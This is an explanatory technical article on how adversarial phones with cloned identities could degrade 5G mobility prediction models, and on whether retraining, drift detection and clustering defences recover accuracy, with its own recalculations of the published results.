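# Retraining a network analytics model on data that includes adversarial devices: whether accuracy recovers and what it costs

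## How an operator trains, checks and retrains a mobility prediction model

Mobile operators can use machine learning to predict where a phone will go next and how long it will stay there. People's habits change, so a model trained on old journeys gradually loses accuracy, and the operator retrains it on newer records. Those records come from every device on the network. If an attacker controls some of the devices and stages their movements to mislead the model, the next training set will include records from these adversarial devices as well as from the legitimate devices of ordinary users.

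Most evidence on what happens then comes from simulations by researchers at Lund University and the equipment maker Ericsson. *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found that staged movements could cut a model's measured accuracy from 75% to 40%. Al Atiiq's doctoral dissertation, *Principles and solutions for improved availability and code vulnerability detection* (2025), reprints that study and adds a second on what happens when the operator retrains.

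### The NWDAF and what its mistakes cost

5G networks have a standard component for this kind of forecasting, the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF). It is part of the core network, the central software that registers devices and routes their traffic. The *Network Data Analytics Functional Description* from 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that specifies mobile networks, divides the NWDAF's work between two logical functions. One trains the models, and the other applies them and answers requests with either statistics about the past or predictions. The NWDAF leaves any action to the part of the network that made the request.

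*Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks*, by Shafiei Ardestani, Saha and colleagues, describes a complete loop of this kind, built on a testbed with simulated phones. The function that forwards user traffic sent reports on it to the NWDAF, a model there identified devices that behaved like bots, and the function that manages data sessions disconnected them. The loop took a few seconds, and no person checked the model's decisions.

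3GPP's *UE related analytics* covers mobility prediction for user equipment (UE), the standards' term for devices. Outside applications and the network functions that manage mobility and sessions can request predictions for one device or a group. The network data analytics function (NWDAF) collects each device's identity, the cells or larger areas it enters and the time of each entry. Where local rules require consent, it excludes subscribers who have refused. The NWDAF returns a list of time slots, each with a start, a duration, one or more likely places and a confidence value.

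3GPP's *Model Evaluation Metrics Enhancement* (2025), a draft amendment to the same specification, describes two uses of the forecast. The mobility function can use it to set a device's registration area, the zone in which the device may move without reporting itself again. It can also use the forecast to plan paging, the signal the network sends through several cells to find an idle phone when a call or message arrives. If the forecast puts the phone in the wrong area, the network pages the wrong cells first.

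Handovers are the more visible case. As a device crosses a city, its base station changes, and sometimes so do the core functions that serve it and the application server behind them. Al Atiiq and colleagues explain that a good forecast allows all of this to be ready before the device arrives. A bad forecast leaves capacity idle in the wrong place and nothing prepared where the device arrives. The handover may also happen too early or too late, or go to the wrong station.

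Errors in the predicted length of stay also matter. The Lund researchers sort stays into bins and round up, because rounding down would reserve less than the device needs, so even a correct forecast can hold capacity slightly too long. Both of their studies measured only accuracy, not failed handovers or wasted capacity, so their results can't be used to estimate how much worse the service gets when accuracy falls by, say, ten points.

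### From connection records to events

Operators do not publish their customers' movements because of privacy law, so the Lund group used a simulator built by Ericsson, with a base station layout from the operator Airtel in India. Each run covers 10,000 legitimate devices over five days, four for training and the fifth for testing. *Enhanced Open-Source NWDAF for Event-Driven Analytics in 5G Networks*, by Daniel, Alhussein and colleagues, reports the same lack of access to operator data and also uses simulated devices.

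The simulator produces one row per subscriber: an identity, a list of base stations with the time of each connection, and the signal strength each time. In the published example, a device connects to base station 12 at minute 163 and to base station 10 at minute 348. The researchers cut such rows into events. An event is one connection of one device to one base station, and its length is the time until that device next connects somewhere else. Here that gives 348 − 163 = 185 minutes at station 12, a little over three hours. (One consequence is that the true length of a stay becomes known only when the device has left, so an operator can never score the most recent events.)

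Each event then receives context, in the form of extra columns:

- the four previous base stations and the times that go with them;
- the four nearest neighbouring stations;
- the device's time in each of five parts of the day, from early morning to night;
- its "home" station, where it stays longest;
- the subscriber identity and the signal strength.

The history columns come only from the device's own past, so adding other devices to the dataset, adversarial or not, does not change a legitimate device's rows. Al Atiiq describes the signal strength as that of the connection to the target station, which a live network could not know before the device arrived. If that description is literal, the simulated forecasts would be somewhat easier than real ones, though this should affect comparisons between simulations less than the absolute figures.

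Two separate models learn from these rows, one to predict the place and the other to predict the bin the stay will fall into. The researchers chose the algorithms with AutoML, software that searches automatically for a learning algorithm and its settings. For commuters, it selected random forest for the place and extra trees for the stay. Both methods combine the votes of many decision trees.

The 10,000 simulated commuters produced 110,811 events, about eleven each. A phone that sits in an office all day produces hardly any events, while one that changes station every few minutes produces hundreds. Every event counts the same in training and in scoring, so the phone that changes station often has far more influence on both.

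### How the studies score a prediction

A prediction counts as correct only if both halves are right. Write *n* for the number of events, and for each event *e* let *l* be the true place and *s* the true bin for the length of stay, with hats for the predicted values. Then

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{l}_e = l_e \ \text{and}\ \hat{s}_e = s_e\right]$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The published version uses a vertical bar between the two conditions, which looks like a conditional probability ("the stay is right, given that the place is right"). It isn't one, because the sum is divided by all predictions and not just by those with the right place. Suppose that out of 1,000 events the model gets the place right in 900, and in 750 of those the stay as well. The formula gives 75%. The conditional reading would give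 83%.

This measure is demanding. If the two models made their mistakes independently, each would have to be right about 87% of the time for the combined figure to reach 75%. The figure also depends heavily on how the devices move. Without any attacker, Al Atiiq and colleagues measured 75.2% for simulated office commuters, 44.8% for devices that wander at random like taxis, and 37.6% for a drifting motion meant to resemble street vendors. The 80.65% that Daniel and colleagues report is not directly comparable, because it covers only the next base station, in a test with four virtual stations and four virtual devices.

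The sum runs over all events, so it gives the *total accuracy*. Restricting it to events from legitimate devices gives the *legitimate accuracy*, which is what the operator's customers would care about. A researcher can compute both in a simulator, but an operator who does not know which devices are adversarial can compute only the total.

### The life of a model

Al Atiiq describes a cycle that begins with the operator training a model on whatever records it has. Nothing depends on the model yet, so the operator can search for a good one for as long as it likes. It then puts the chosen model into service and, at fixed intervals, compares the model's predictions with what the devices actually did.

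The operator leaves the model unchanged as long as its accuracy holds up. When accuracy drops, ordinary users may have changed their habits, or adversarial devices may have joined the network. The operator checks for adversarial devices first by looking for abnormal devices, setting their data aside and measuring accuracy again. If accuracy is back to normal, the operator keeps the existing model. If it is still low, the operator concludes that habits have changed, retrains the model on the records of the devices it now believes are legitimate, and puts the retrained model into service.

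That last inference can fail, because a low figure after the exclusion points to changed habits only if the exclusion caught the adversarial devices. If it missed them, they are still lowering the figure, and an operator that has followed every step in order trains on the attacker's records, believing they are clean. Al Atiiq's retraining study starts from this failure and suggests two ways it could happen. The attacker may use a movement pattern that the detector has never seen, or devices with a long history of normal behaviour may turn adversarial while the model is in service.

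An operator can retrain a model in two ways. In *refitting*, it keeps the algorithm and its settings and trains them on newer data. In *reselection*, it runs a new AutoML search each time, so the algorithm may change. Reselection usually happens under time pressure, because the network is meanwhile running on a model the operator knows is poor.

A newer model may not be better, even without an attacker. In *When MLOps Meets NWDAF to Enable Autonomous Next Generation Network Analytics*, Ameur, Brik and Ksentini built an open-source NWDAF that stores every version of a model. They trained a detector of abnormal behaviour five times. Its mean squared error fell from 0.0280 in the first version to 0.0140 in the third, then rose slightly to 0.0148 by the fifth. They give this rise as the reason for keeping old versions, so that the operator can go back to one. The cycle in the Lund studies has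 no step for going back, and each new model replaces the old one.

### What the 3GPP specification requires

Al Atiiq writes that the 3GPP standards "mandate" retraining and the identification and exclusion of abnormal devices, citing clause 5.1 of a 2022 version of TS 23.288. Later versions are worded more loosely. Release 19 is the current published generation, and its companion document on signalling, ETSI's *Network Data Analytics signalling flows* (2026), came out in July 2026. Release 19's accuracy rules are in 3GPP's *TS 23.288 V19.1.0* (2024), and the Release 18 version of clause 5.1 covers abnormal devices.

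| Step | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Checking accuracy | the NWDAF "may have" this capability (3GPP, Release 19) | optional |
| Measuring accuracy | correct predictions out of all predictions, plus the number of samples (3GPP, Release 19) | fixed, but each implementation decides what counts as correct |
| Finding abnormal devices | the NWDAF "is to detect" their data (3GPP, Release 18) | expected |
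| Removing their data | it "may delete" the data (3GPP, Release 18) | optional |
| Training without their data | it "may generate" a new model (3GPP, Release 18) | optional |
| Retraining after a loss of accuracy | it "may reselect" a model or retrain the existing one (3GPP, Release 19) | optional |

ETSI, the European standards institute that republishes the 3GPP texts, states at the front of *Architecture enhancements for 5G System (5GS) to support network data analytics services* (2024) that its drafting rules govern how to read "shall", "should" and "may". On a fair reading, only the detection of abnormal devices comes close to a requirement. The stronger interpretation may come from the sentence in clause 5.1, which opens with the aim "to guarantee the accuracy" of the output.

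The draft amendment on metrics, which starts from version 19.5.0, leaves both permissive "may" phrases in place. In Release 20, it would add a second kind of score for models that predict a continuous quantity, a loss computed from the differences between predicted and actual values. The loss would measure error more finely than counting predictions as right or wrong, but the proposal would not separate legitimate from adversarial devices in either score.

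Nothing in these clauses requires an operator that suspects an attack to retrain on data it distrusts. The specification also lets the operator wait before retraining. A part of the network that uses the predictions can set an accuracy threshold, and when the score falls below it, the NWDAF can tell that part to stop relying on the output. That part can then do without predictions for a while or ask for new ones. The cycle in the Lund studies does not include this option. If accuracy is still low after the operator has set aside the devices it judges abnormal, the operator retrains.

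Ameur and colleagues point out that Release 17 split training from analytics but left the orchestration of training, the versioning of models and continuous retraining out of scope, so each implementer improvises. 3GPP does list ways to detect that a model has degraded, including comparing predictions with later observations and collecting feedback from the users of the predictions. It also notes that if the network acts on a prediction, the action may change the outcome later used to score that prediction, a problem that can arise without any attacker. The only trust rating the clause mentions is for outside applications that supply data, not for devices.

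### Poisoning, evasion and drift

A deployed model can look worse for three reasons. One is *drift*, a change over time in the data or in the pattern the model is supposed to predict. A new metro line or a shift to working from home could cause drift without anyone intending harm. Operators retrain on recent data because it is the right response to drift.

*Evasion* means misleading a trained model through the inputs it receives in use. *Data poisoning* means corrupting a model through its training data. Al Atiiq takes this division from a report by the US standards institute NIST, which classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur. The report also distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the model itself, but the Lund studies do not cover model poisoning.

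In the NWDAF case, the same movements by the same devices can be an evasion attack at first and a data poisoning attack later. Al Atiiq and colleagues class the attack as evasion while the deployed model is only making predictions about the devices. It becomes data poisoning once the operator retrains the model on their records as part of its own maintenance, without the attacker having to do anything new.

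### The attacker assumed in the studies

The attacker in these simulations controls a small share of the devices on the network and can give several of them the same subscriber identity, so that they appear to the operator as one device. In the *jump attack*, the most effective of the patterns tested, two such devices connect in turn at different places, and the network records what looks like a single phone jumping back and forth. Neither device has to move. This matters because the researchers require an attack to be cheap, and they consider it unrealistic to carry large numbers of phones around a city for days.

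In the first study, the attacker has at most 200 devices against 10,000 legitimate ones. The retraining study uses 50 to 1,000 attacker devices, a share of 0.5% to 10%. To match 10% of a national operator's customers, an attacker would need millions of devices, although far fewer might be enough in one district if the operator trained a separate model for it.

The attacker cannot see inside the model and does not know when the operator will retrain, but does not need to know the date, because devices that are kept running will be in the training data whenever retraining happens. In the cycle described above, a fall in accuracy triggers retraining, and the attacker causes that fall. Al Atiiq leaves aside an attacker who knows how long the operator's AutoML search takes and uses that knowledge to provoke one retraining after another.

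The retraining study deliberately assumes the worst case, in which the operator catches none of the adversarial devices before training. This is a reasonable way to test a model's robustness, but the results only describe what happens when detection fails completely. If a detector caught half the devices, the effect on the model would fall between these results and those of training without adversarial devices.

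Al Atiiq and colleagues think that a well-funded attacker could buy the devices, for example as a large batch of connected sensors or appliances. According to a 3GPP security report they cite, an attacker could also take over the same application on a great many cellular devices, and unattended equipment such as shared bicycles is easy to hijack. The report is about floods of signalling traffic, and the researchers extrapolate that the same equipment could produce staged movements. They point to the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked internet-connected devices, as a precedent for the scale. When they presented the work in 2023, they knew of no such attack on a mobility model in a real NWDAF, and they ran their own attacks only in the simulator.

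## Reading a fall in accuracy: what the drop from 75% to 40% measures

In November 2023, Al Atiiq and colleagues presented what was, to their knowledge, the first attack on an NWDAF mobility model, and the later retraining studies build on their experiment. It took only 100 adversarial devices to lower the model's accuracy from 75% to 40%. The model still predicted legitimate devices as well as before, but the attacker's phones added thousands of badly predicted events to the average. An operator who saw only the drop would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model had stopped working for its customers.

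### Four ways to stage a movement

The researchers attacked separate models for three simulated populations: commuters (75.2% accurate without an attacker), taxi-like wanderers (44.8%) and street vendors (37.6%). They did not pool the populations because poor results for one group would hide good results for another. They therefore assumed that the operator knows each device's type before the attack begins, for instance from its history.

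They then added the records of up to 200 adversarial devices, which followed one of four patterns. In the two-device jump attack, two phones share an identity and take turns connecting at stations the attacker picks at random, so the apparent journey may be too fast for any vehicle. The five- and ten-device versions work the same way.

In the last pattern, which the researchers call the Google Maps attack, someone walks a route with a bundle of phones, without any cloning. The idea comes from Simon Weckert, who in 2020 carried phones in a basket to make Google Maps show a traffic jam.

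The two-device version lowered accuracy fastest, the larger groups lowered it more slowly, and the carried phones barely affected it. Al Atiiq and colleagues explain this by the number of events each pattern generates. Only one phone in a group is connected at any moment, and each group makes one connection per time step. Over ten steps, ten phones therefore generate 50 events as five pairs, 20 as two groups of five, and 10 as a single group. The event counts they published for 200 adversarial devices are in roughly the same ratio. The last column below is calculated from those counts.

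| Pattern | Identities | Events | Events per identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-device jump | 100 | 142,560 | 1,426 |
| Five-device jump | 40 | 56,736 | 1,418 |
| Ten-device jump | 20 | 27,792 | 1,390 |
| Carried phones | 200 | 6,861 | 34 |
| Legitimate commuters, for comparison | 10,000 | 110,811 | 11 |

A cloned identity generates about 1,400 events whatever the size of its group. If the counts cover all five days, that is one new connection roughly every five minutes. With a fixed number of phones, the attacker therefore gets the most events from as many identities as possible, and two phones are the fewest that can appear to travel without anyone carrying them. Switching more often would also help, and the researchers expect shorter stays to lower accuracy much faster. (The steady rhythm of the jumps is also what let them separate these devices with a simple clustering method.)

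### Legitimate accuracy did not change

When the researchers scored only the legitimate events, they saw no noticeable change in accuracy. The set-up makes this almost certain, because the model was already trained and the attack left the rows of legitimate devices unchanged. If a model's inputs included something shared between devices, such as the number of phones at a station, the attack could also change its predictions for legitimate devices.

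The total accuracy is then a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{total}} = \frac{N_L A_L + N_A A_A}{N_L + N_A}$$

Here $N_L$ and $N_A$ are the numbers of legitimate and adversarial events, and $A_L$ and $A_A$ are the model's accuracy on each. Total accuracy falls if the model predicts adversarial devices less accurately than legitimate ones, and rises if it predicts them more accurately, even though $A_L$ stays the same.

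The score did rise in one case, when the carried phones slightly improved it for the taxi-like population. The researchers call this paradoxical and attribute it to the carried phones being more predictable than devices wandering at random. In the formula, this means $A_A$ was above 44.8%. The effect was small because the carried phones produced only 6,861 events. Against commuters, those events could have lowered the score by at most 4.4 points, to 70.8%, even if the model had got them all wrong.

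A fall like this can still do harm. The network may reserve capacity for journeys that nobody is making. An operator that uses the accuracy threshold in the 3GPP specification might also tell other parts of the network to stop relying on forecasts that are still right for three in four legitimate events. The researchers worried most about the retraining that the fall may trigger. They expected retraining to lower accuracy on legitimate events, but had not yet tested this.

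### Why the formula gives 46% and not 40%

The published counts allow a check of the headline result. If 200 jumping phones produce 142,560 events, 100 produce about 71,280. Suppose the model gets every one of those wrong, which is the worst possible case for the score. Then

$$A_{\text{total}} = \frac{110{,}811 \times 0.752 + 71{,}280 \times 0}{110{,}811 + 71{,}280} \approx 0.458$$

This is about 46%, six points above the reported 40%. The assumption about adversarial events cannot explain the gap, because any correct prediction among them would raise the total further above 40%.

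The researchers summarize the mechanism by saying that mean accuracy goes down "by the proportion of adversarial events", which is 39% here. The correct way to apply this is to multiply 75.2% by the remaining 61%, which gives 46% again. Subtracting 39 points from 75.2% gives 36%, which overstates the loss because the model was already wrong on a quarter of the legitimate events.

The most likely explanation is that the counts and the accuracy figure cover different sets of events. The counts come from the clustering experiment, while the accuracy comes from the fifth day alone. On an average day, the commuters would produce about 22,000 events and the 100 jumping phones about 14,000. But the last event of each device has no known length. If the researchers dropped those rows and the published counts still include them, the commuters would lose 10,000 events on the test day and the attacker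 only 50. The formula would then give about 35%, so a rule that removes only some of the commuters' events could easily produce 40%. Each commuter has only about two events a day, so choices like this can change their total a lot.

Other explanations fit less well:

- The figure of 100 might count cloned identities and not phones. That would mean 200 phones, and the formula would give 33%, which is too low.
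- Legitimate accuracy might have fallen as well. It would have had to drop to about 66%, which the researchers would surely have noticed, and a fixed model fed the same rows has no reason to get worse.
- The 40% might be a loose reading of a curve. On the published counts, the score reaches 40% at about 137 phones.

None of this changes the direction of the result, but a six-point gap matters to anyone who uses the formula in reverse to estimate the number of adversarial devices on the network from a fall in accuracy. With these figures, the estimate would be 137 when the true number was 100.

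### One per cent of the devices, 39% of the events

The studies describe the size of an attack by the device share, that is, the number of adversarial devices relative to legitimate ones. The model's score depends on the event share. The two are related by

$$\text{event share} = \frac{d\,r}{1 + d\,r}$$

where $d$ is the device share and $r$ is how many times more events an adversarial device produces than a legitimate one. In the first experiment a jumping phone averaged 713 events and a commuter 11, so $r$ is about 64. The table below applies this event rate to the retraining study's range of 50 to 1,000 adversarial devices. These are calculations, not measurements, and the last column assumes that the model gets every adversarial event wrong and is never retrained.

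| Adversarial devices | Device share | Event share | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 24% | 57% |
| 100 | 1% | 39% | 46% |
| 200 | 2% | 56% | 33% |
| 500 | 5% | 76% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 87% | 10% |

An attacker with about 155 phones, or 1.6% of the legitimate number, produces half of all records, so phrases such as "10% adversarial" are hard to interpret. *Resilient automatic model selection for mobility prediction* (Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2025) reports stable accuracy after retraining with up to 10% adversarial mobility data in the training set, provided the operator keeps one well-chosen model. If that means 10% of devices, as it did in the earlier retraining study, the attacker may have supplied most of the training records. If it means 10% of events, about 17 jumping phones would be enough to produce them, and the test was much milder.

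The result also depends on how active the legitimate devices are. The simulated vendors changed station often and produced 613,306 events, about 61 each, while the wanderers produced 80,930, so the same attack makes up a much smaller share of the total for the vendors. According to the formula, 100 jumping phones would lower the vendors' score from 37.6% to 33.7% and the wanderers' score from 44.8% to 23.8%.

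Real commuters probably connect to more than two stations a day. If commuters produced as many events as the simulated vendors, 100 jumping phones would lower the 75.2% accuracy only to about 67%. The fall to 40% is therefore partly due to the simulator. The researchers say that results on real data would differ, but they expect the principle to hold. That seems right for the averaging effect, which requires only that some devices produce many events that the model predicts badly.

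### Forecasts of total traffic are different

Operators also forecast how much data each base station will have to carry. An attacker can do direct harm here before any retraining, because each forecast is of the total across all devices. A phone that sends extra data changes the model's input for everyone that station serves, and no row of the data describes a legitimate user alone.

Earlier work on these models looked mostly at attacks on training. *Breaking Boundaries* (2023) covers attackers who alter the historical traffic data that an operator uses to train a central model. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2024) covers fake base stations that join a federated system and inject false traffic into it. In such a system, many stations train a shared model without pooling their data.

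In *DEEXP*, Moghadas Gholian, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) attacked models that were already trained. They used real traffic records from Milan and another large European city, divided each city into squares 325 metres wide, and trained 1,764 small neural networks. Each network forecast the load in one square from the last three ten-minute readings in the 5-by-5 block around it. In their scenario, the attacker uses infected phones or other connected equipment to send extra data through a chosen station.

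Extra traffic of up to 10% of the average raised the prediction error by as much as 100% among the worst-hit tenth of models, and about 20% extra raised it by 250%. The choice of station mattered, but the busiest stations were not the most sensitive, and a station's traffic had almost no correlation with its effect on the forecast. At some stations, extra traffic made the model underestimate demand in the central square, so the operator would reserve too little capacity for the real customers there.

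Part of that measured error may not be a mistake in the forecast. Moghadas Gholian and colleagues compared the forecasts with the real traffic series. But if the attacker keeps sending data, the station has to carry it, so a higher forecast may be correct about the load even if the operator would prefer not to serve it. This ambiguity does not arise in the mobility case, where the legitimate devices' journeys stay the same whatever the attacker does.

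An attacker on a live network also has to work in real time, and this makes the attack harder. Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, assume that the attacker cannot change readings already taken and does not know the future load. At each step their attacker does the following:

1. It estimates the next reading with a forecasting model of its own.
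2. It asks the target model, or a copy trained on observed traffic, what it would forecast if the current load were unchanged, higher or lower.
3. It applies whichever change would cost the operator most, or none if neither would raise the cost.

To raise the load, the attacker sends extra data. To lower it, the attacker disconnects devices that it normally keeps active.

The target model in this study forecasts how much capacity to reserve, and its training penalises errors unequally. Reserving too much wastes money, while reserving too little can breach a service agreement and incur penalties. Traffic is scaled so that the range seen in training runs from 0 to 1. Under the researchers' settings, an excess of 0.1 costs nothing and a larger excess costs proportionally more. Any shortfall costs at least 1, the same as an excess of 1.1, which is larger than the whole range. When the attacker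 could forecast the load accurately, changes equal to 10% of peak traffic raised the average cost from 0.13 to 0.31. The effect was smaller with a less accurate attacker.

Each altered reading also becomes an input to the next six forecasts, because the model uses the last six readings for each forecast. In the Lund mobility model, a false connection carries over only into later rows for the same cloned identity.

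A traffic model produces one number per station, so an operator cannot divide its error between legitimate and adversarial devices afterward. To separate the two, the operator would have to subtract the suspect traffic from the inputs and run the model again. Moghadas Gholian and colleagues also point out that concerts, sports events and natural disasters cause sudden changes in load without any attacker.

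### Splitting the score by device

For a mobility model the check is much simpler, and an operator should make it before deciding anything about retraining. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy when the operator put the model into service and $w$ the share of events that now come from the suspect devices. The formula for total accuracy can be rearranged to divide the fall into two parts:

$$A_0 - A_{\text{total}} = (A_0 - A_L) + w\,(A_L - A_A)$$

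The term $A_0 - A_L$ is the drop in accuracy for ordinary customers. The other term is the effect of the mix, meaning the drop caused by adding devices that the model predicts badly. In the calculation with 100 jumping phones, accuracy falls 29 points, all of it from the mix. Retraining on newer data addresses the drop for ordinary customers, which is zero in this case.

The operator cannot compute $A_L$ exactly, but it can estimate it by measuring the model's current accuracy on the devices whose records it used when it accepted the model. If accuracy on this group is still about 75% while the total has fallen to 40%, the habits of existing customers have not changed. If it is 66%, their habits have changed, whatever else is happening on the network. The estimate would be misleading if the attacker had taken over many of these devices.

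The operator can also compute an accuracy for each device and average over devices, so that each identity counts once however many events it generates. One hundred jumping phones appear as only 50 identities. Even if the model got all their events wrong, this average would fall only to 74.8%, assuming that the average commuter's own score is 75.2%. At 1,000 phones it would still be about 72%, while the ordinary score would be 10%. A large difference between the two measures means that a few very active devices caused the fall. To move the per-device average, an attacker would need thousands of separate identities, which costs far more than making a few of them jump.

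The accuracy report in the 3GPP specification gives the number of samples as well as the score, which is a clue to why accuracy fell. In this example, events rise by 64% while identities on the network rise by 0.5%. Commuters who had only changed their routes would not cause that pattern.

The split does not show that an attack is under way, since the mix can change for innocent reasons. If 1,000 of the simulated street vendors joined the 10,000 commuters, and the model for each group kept its usual accuracy, the combined score would fall from 75% to about 62%, even though nobody had become harder to predict and nobody was an attacker. The vendors are real customers, and the operator may well want a better model for them. It has no such interest in jumping phones, so once the split has shown that the mix is responsible, the next step is to find out what kind of devices have joined.

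## Telling adversarial devices from a real change in behaviour

Once an operator knows that accuracy fell because the model predicts new devices badly, it still has to find out what those devices are. Their records may come from delivery riders, rented bicycles or an attacker's phones, and the operator needs to know which before deciding whether to include them in the next training set.

The published form of the jump attack is easy to recognise, because hardly any customers connect to a new station every five minutes, day and night. But an attacker can remove most of the telltale signs, some of them without any drawback. Because adversarial devices are rare, a detector that is right 99% of the time may still flag as many ordinary customers as attackers.

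### What sets off a drift alarm

A drift detector either compares new data with old data or watches the model's mistakes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to compare data. For a quantity such as the length of stay, it takes an older and a newer sample and works out, for every length *x*, what share of each sample is no longer than *x*. The result is the largest gap between the two shares:

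$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x) \right|$$

Suppose ten stays from last month lasted 20, 45, 60, 90, 120, 185, 240, 400, 480 and 540 minutes, and ten from this week lasted 5, 5, 5, 5, 45, 90, 185, 240, 480 and 540. Stays of five minutes or less make up 0% of the old sample and 40% of the new one. No other length gives a larger gap, so *D* = 0.4. For two samples of *n* stays each, the usual threshold is about 1.36 × √(2/*n*). With ten stays in each sample, the threshold is 0.61, so there is no alarm. With 100 stays in each, in the same proportions, the threshold is 0.19 and the alarm goes off.

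The five-minute stays could come from a cloned identity or from passengers on a new tram, and *D* would be 0.4 either way. The test is also very sensitive on a network. With 22,000 events a day, roughly what the simulated commuters produce, the threshold drops to 0.013, and an ordinary Saturday would probably exceed it. (The formula assumes independent observations, which successive stays of one phone are not, so false alarms would be more frequent still.)

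Detectors that track a model's errors are the most widely used kind, according to the survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026). A classic example, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), tracks the running error rate. In its usual form, DDM raises the alarm when the current rate plus its own standard deviation exceeds the lowest rate so far plus three standard deviations. Suppose the model has got 25% of 2,000 predictions wrong, its lowest rate so far, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The threshold is then 27.9%. If 100 jumping phones begin to supply 39% of the events and the model gets them all wrong, DDM raises the alarm after about 140 more events, or six minutes. New customers would set it off just as quickly if the model predicted them equally badly.

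*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes how systems typically respond to detected drift. They start storing recent records at a warning level and, at the higher alarm level, replace the old model with one trained on those records. In an attack, the attacker's share of the data is highest in these stored records. Korycki and Krawczyk say that existing detectors cannot tell real drift from adversarial drift, and warn that an attacker could use this to force a needless update or slow down a necessary one. They propose a detector that limits the influence of corrupted records, and report that it held up well against injected false data.

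### Naming the type of change is not naming the cause

Detectors that compare inputs and detectors that watch errors also fail in different ways. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) points out that accuracy can fall while the inputs look the same as before, which a comparison of inputs cannot detect. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested detectors on artificial data streams of 20,000 records, most with a change halfway. One detector that compares only inputs gave no false alarms but missed every change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. EDDM, a variant of the error-watching detector DDM, gave a false alarm in every run.

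Oda's own monitor measures both and labels each alarm as real or virtual drift. *Real* drift means the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, and the advice is to retrain. *Virtual* drift means only the inputs have moved, and the operator can keep the deployed model. The monitor labelled every change correctly and gave no false alarms in 40 runs, though it needed 500 to 1,650 records to react. Skipping retraining under virtual drift also saved labelled records, since a policy of always retraining used 2,000 of them on those streams to gain 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

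An attacker could produce either type of drift. Jumping phones produce inputs the model has never seen, such as strings of five-minute stays at unrelated stations. The monitor would probably class this as virtual drift, and the advice to keep the model would be right. If the attacker's devices instead copy the history of ordinary commuters and then connect somewhere unexpected, the change looks like real drift, and the advice would be to retrain on the attacker's records.

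In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (October 2026) trained five kinds of continuously updated model on traffic from connected devices, corrupted up to 100% of the training records, and counted the alarms from the drift detector EDDM. One model produced 13 alarms whether noise affected none, 40% or all of the records. Another produced 0, 24 and 0 alarms at the same three levels. The number of alarms was no guide to the amount of poisoned data.

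They also counted how many alarms coincided with a poisoned record, and found at most one per run. This may not mean that alarms and poisoning are unrelated, because they probably counted the alarms on different records from the ones they had poisoned. In the runs where they flipped every training label, any alarm during training should have coincided with a poisoned record, yet they found no overlap.

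Maintainers sometimes use a drift detector to choose training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, study systems in which the detector picks the files least like the old training set, an analyst inspects them, and they go into the next training set. For a mobility model, this rule would select jumping phones first. Those records should be included if customers have changed but excluded if someone is attacking, so the analyst's check matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues note that a successful attacker must both fool the classifier and avoid being selected for the analyst's inspection.

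### The k-means defence

Al Atiiq and colleagues tried to sort the records themselves. They used k-means clustering, which groups similar records without needing labelled examples of attacks. It works as follows:

1. Choose the number of groups. The researchers chose two, one for legitimate and one for adversarial records.
2. Pick a starting centre for each group.
3. Assign every record to the nearest centre.
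4. Move each centre to the average of its records, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the groups stop changing.

The software repeats this from ten different starting points and keeps the tightest grouping.

Length of stay separated the groups. Al Atiiq and colleagues plotted one simulated street vendor and one jumping identity on the fifth day. The vendor's stays vary in length, while the jumping identity's are all the same. From this they conclude that k-means is an adequate way to keep adversarial records out of retraining. They do not report what share of adversarial records k-means caught or how many legitimate ones it flagged, for this attack or any other.

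The test conditions were also favourable, because almost half the records came from the attacker (701,847 adversarial and 805,047 legitimate). *Zero-Touch Networks* (El Rajab, Yang and Shami, 2023) lists among the limits of k-means that it assumes round groups of equal size and depends on its starting points. With 100 jumping phones among the 10,000 vendors, the adversarial share of records would be about 10%.

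Clustering stays by length alone can also group customers' short stops with an attacker's. Suppose an attacker's jumping identity has five stays of 5 minutes, and a customer has stays of 20, 60, 185, 240 and 480 minutes. The best k-means split into two groups falls between 60 and 185 minutes, which puts two of the customer's stays in the same group as the attacker's five. An operator that deleted this group would delete many of its customers' short stops.

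Grouping devices by how much their stays vary would work better here. The standard deviation of stay length is 0 minutes for the jumping identity and 163 minutes for the customer. The published plot shows this contrast, but a method that treats each event separately cannot use it directly. The researchers list the simulator's raw rows as the input but do not explain how they turned a path of stations into numbers that k-means can compare.

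### What it costs the attacker to vary the pattern

Al Atiiq and colleagues expect a smarter attacker to randomise the length of stay, and leave this case to future work. Varying the stays does not in itself reduce the number of events, although they describe a trade-off between the two. If each stay lasts a random time between one and nine minutes, the average is still five minutes and the number of events is the same. The attacker loses events only by staying longer on average, which becomes necessary once the operator also looks at how often a device changes station.

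The table shows what an attacker with 100 phones, paired into 50 identities, would lose by making longer stays among the simulated commuters. The figures are calculated from the published counts and assume that the model gets every adversarial event wrong.

| Average stay | Adversarial events in five days | Event share | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 71,280 | 39% | 46% |
| 10 minutes | 36,000 | 25% | 57% |
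| 30 minutes | 12,000 | 10% | 68% |
| 2 hours | 3,000 | 3% | 73% |
| as long as a commuter's | about 550 | 0.5% | 75% |

If an attacker's identities were no more active than commuters, the attacker would need about 6,400 identities to regain a 39% event share. With each identity cloned across two phones, that is nearly 13,000 phones instead of 100. Checking the number of events per device is therefore crude but useful, because the attacker must either be noticed or buy many more phones.

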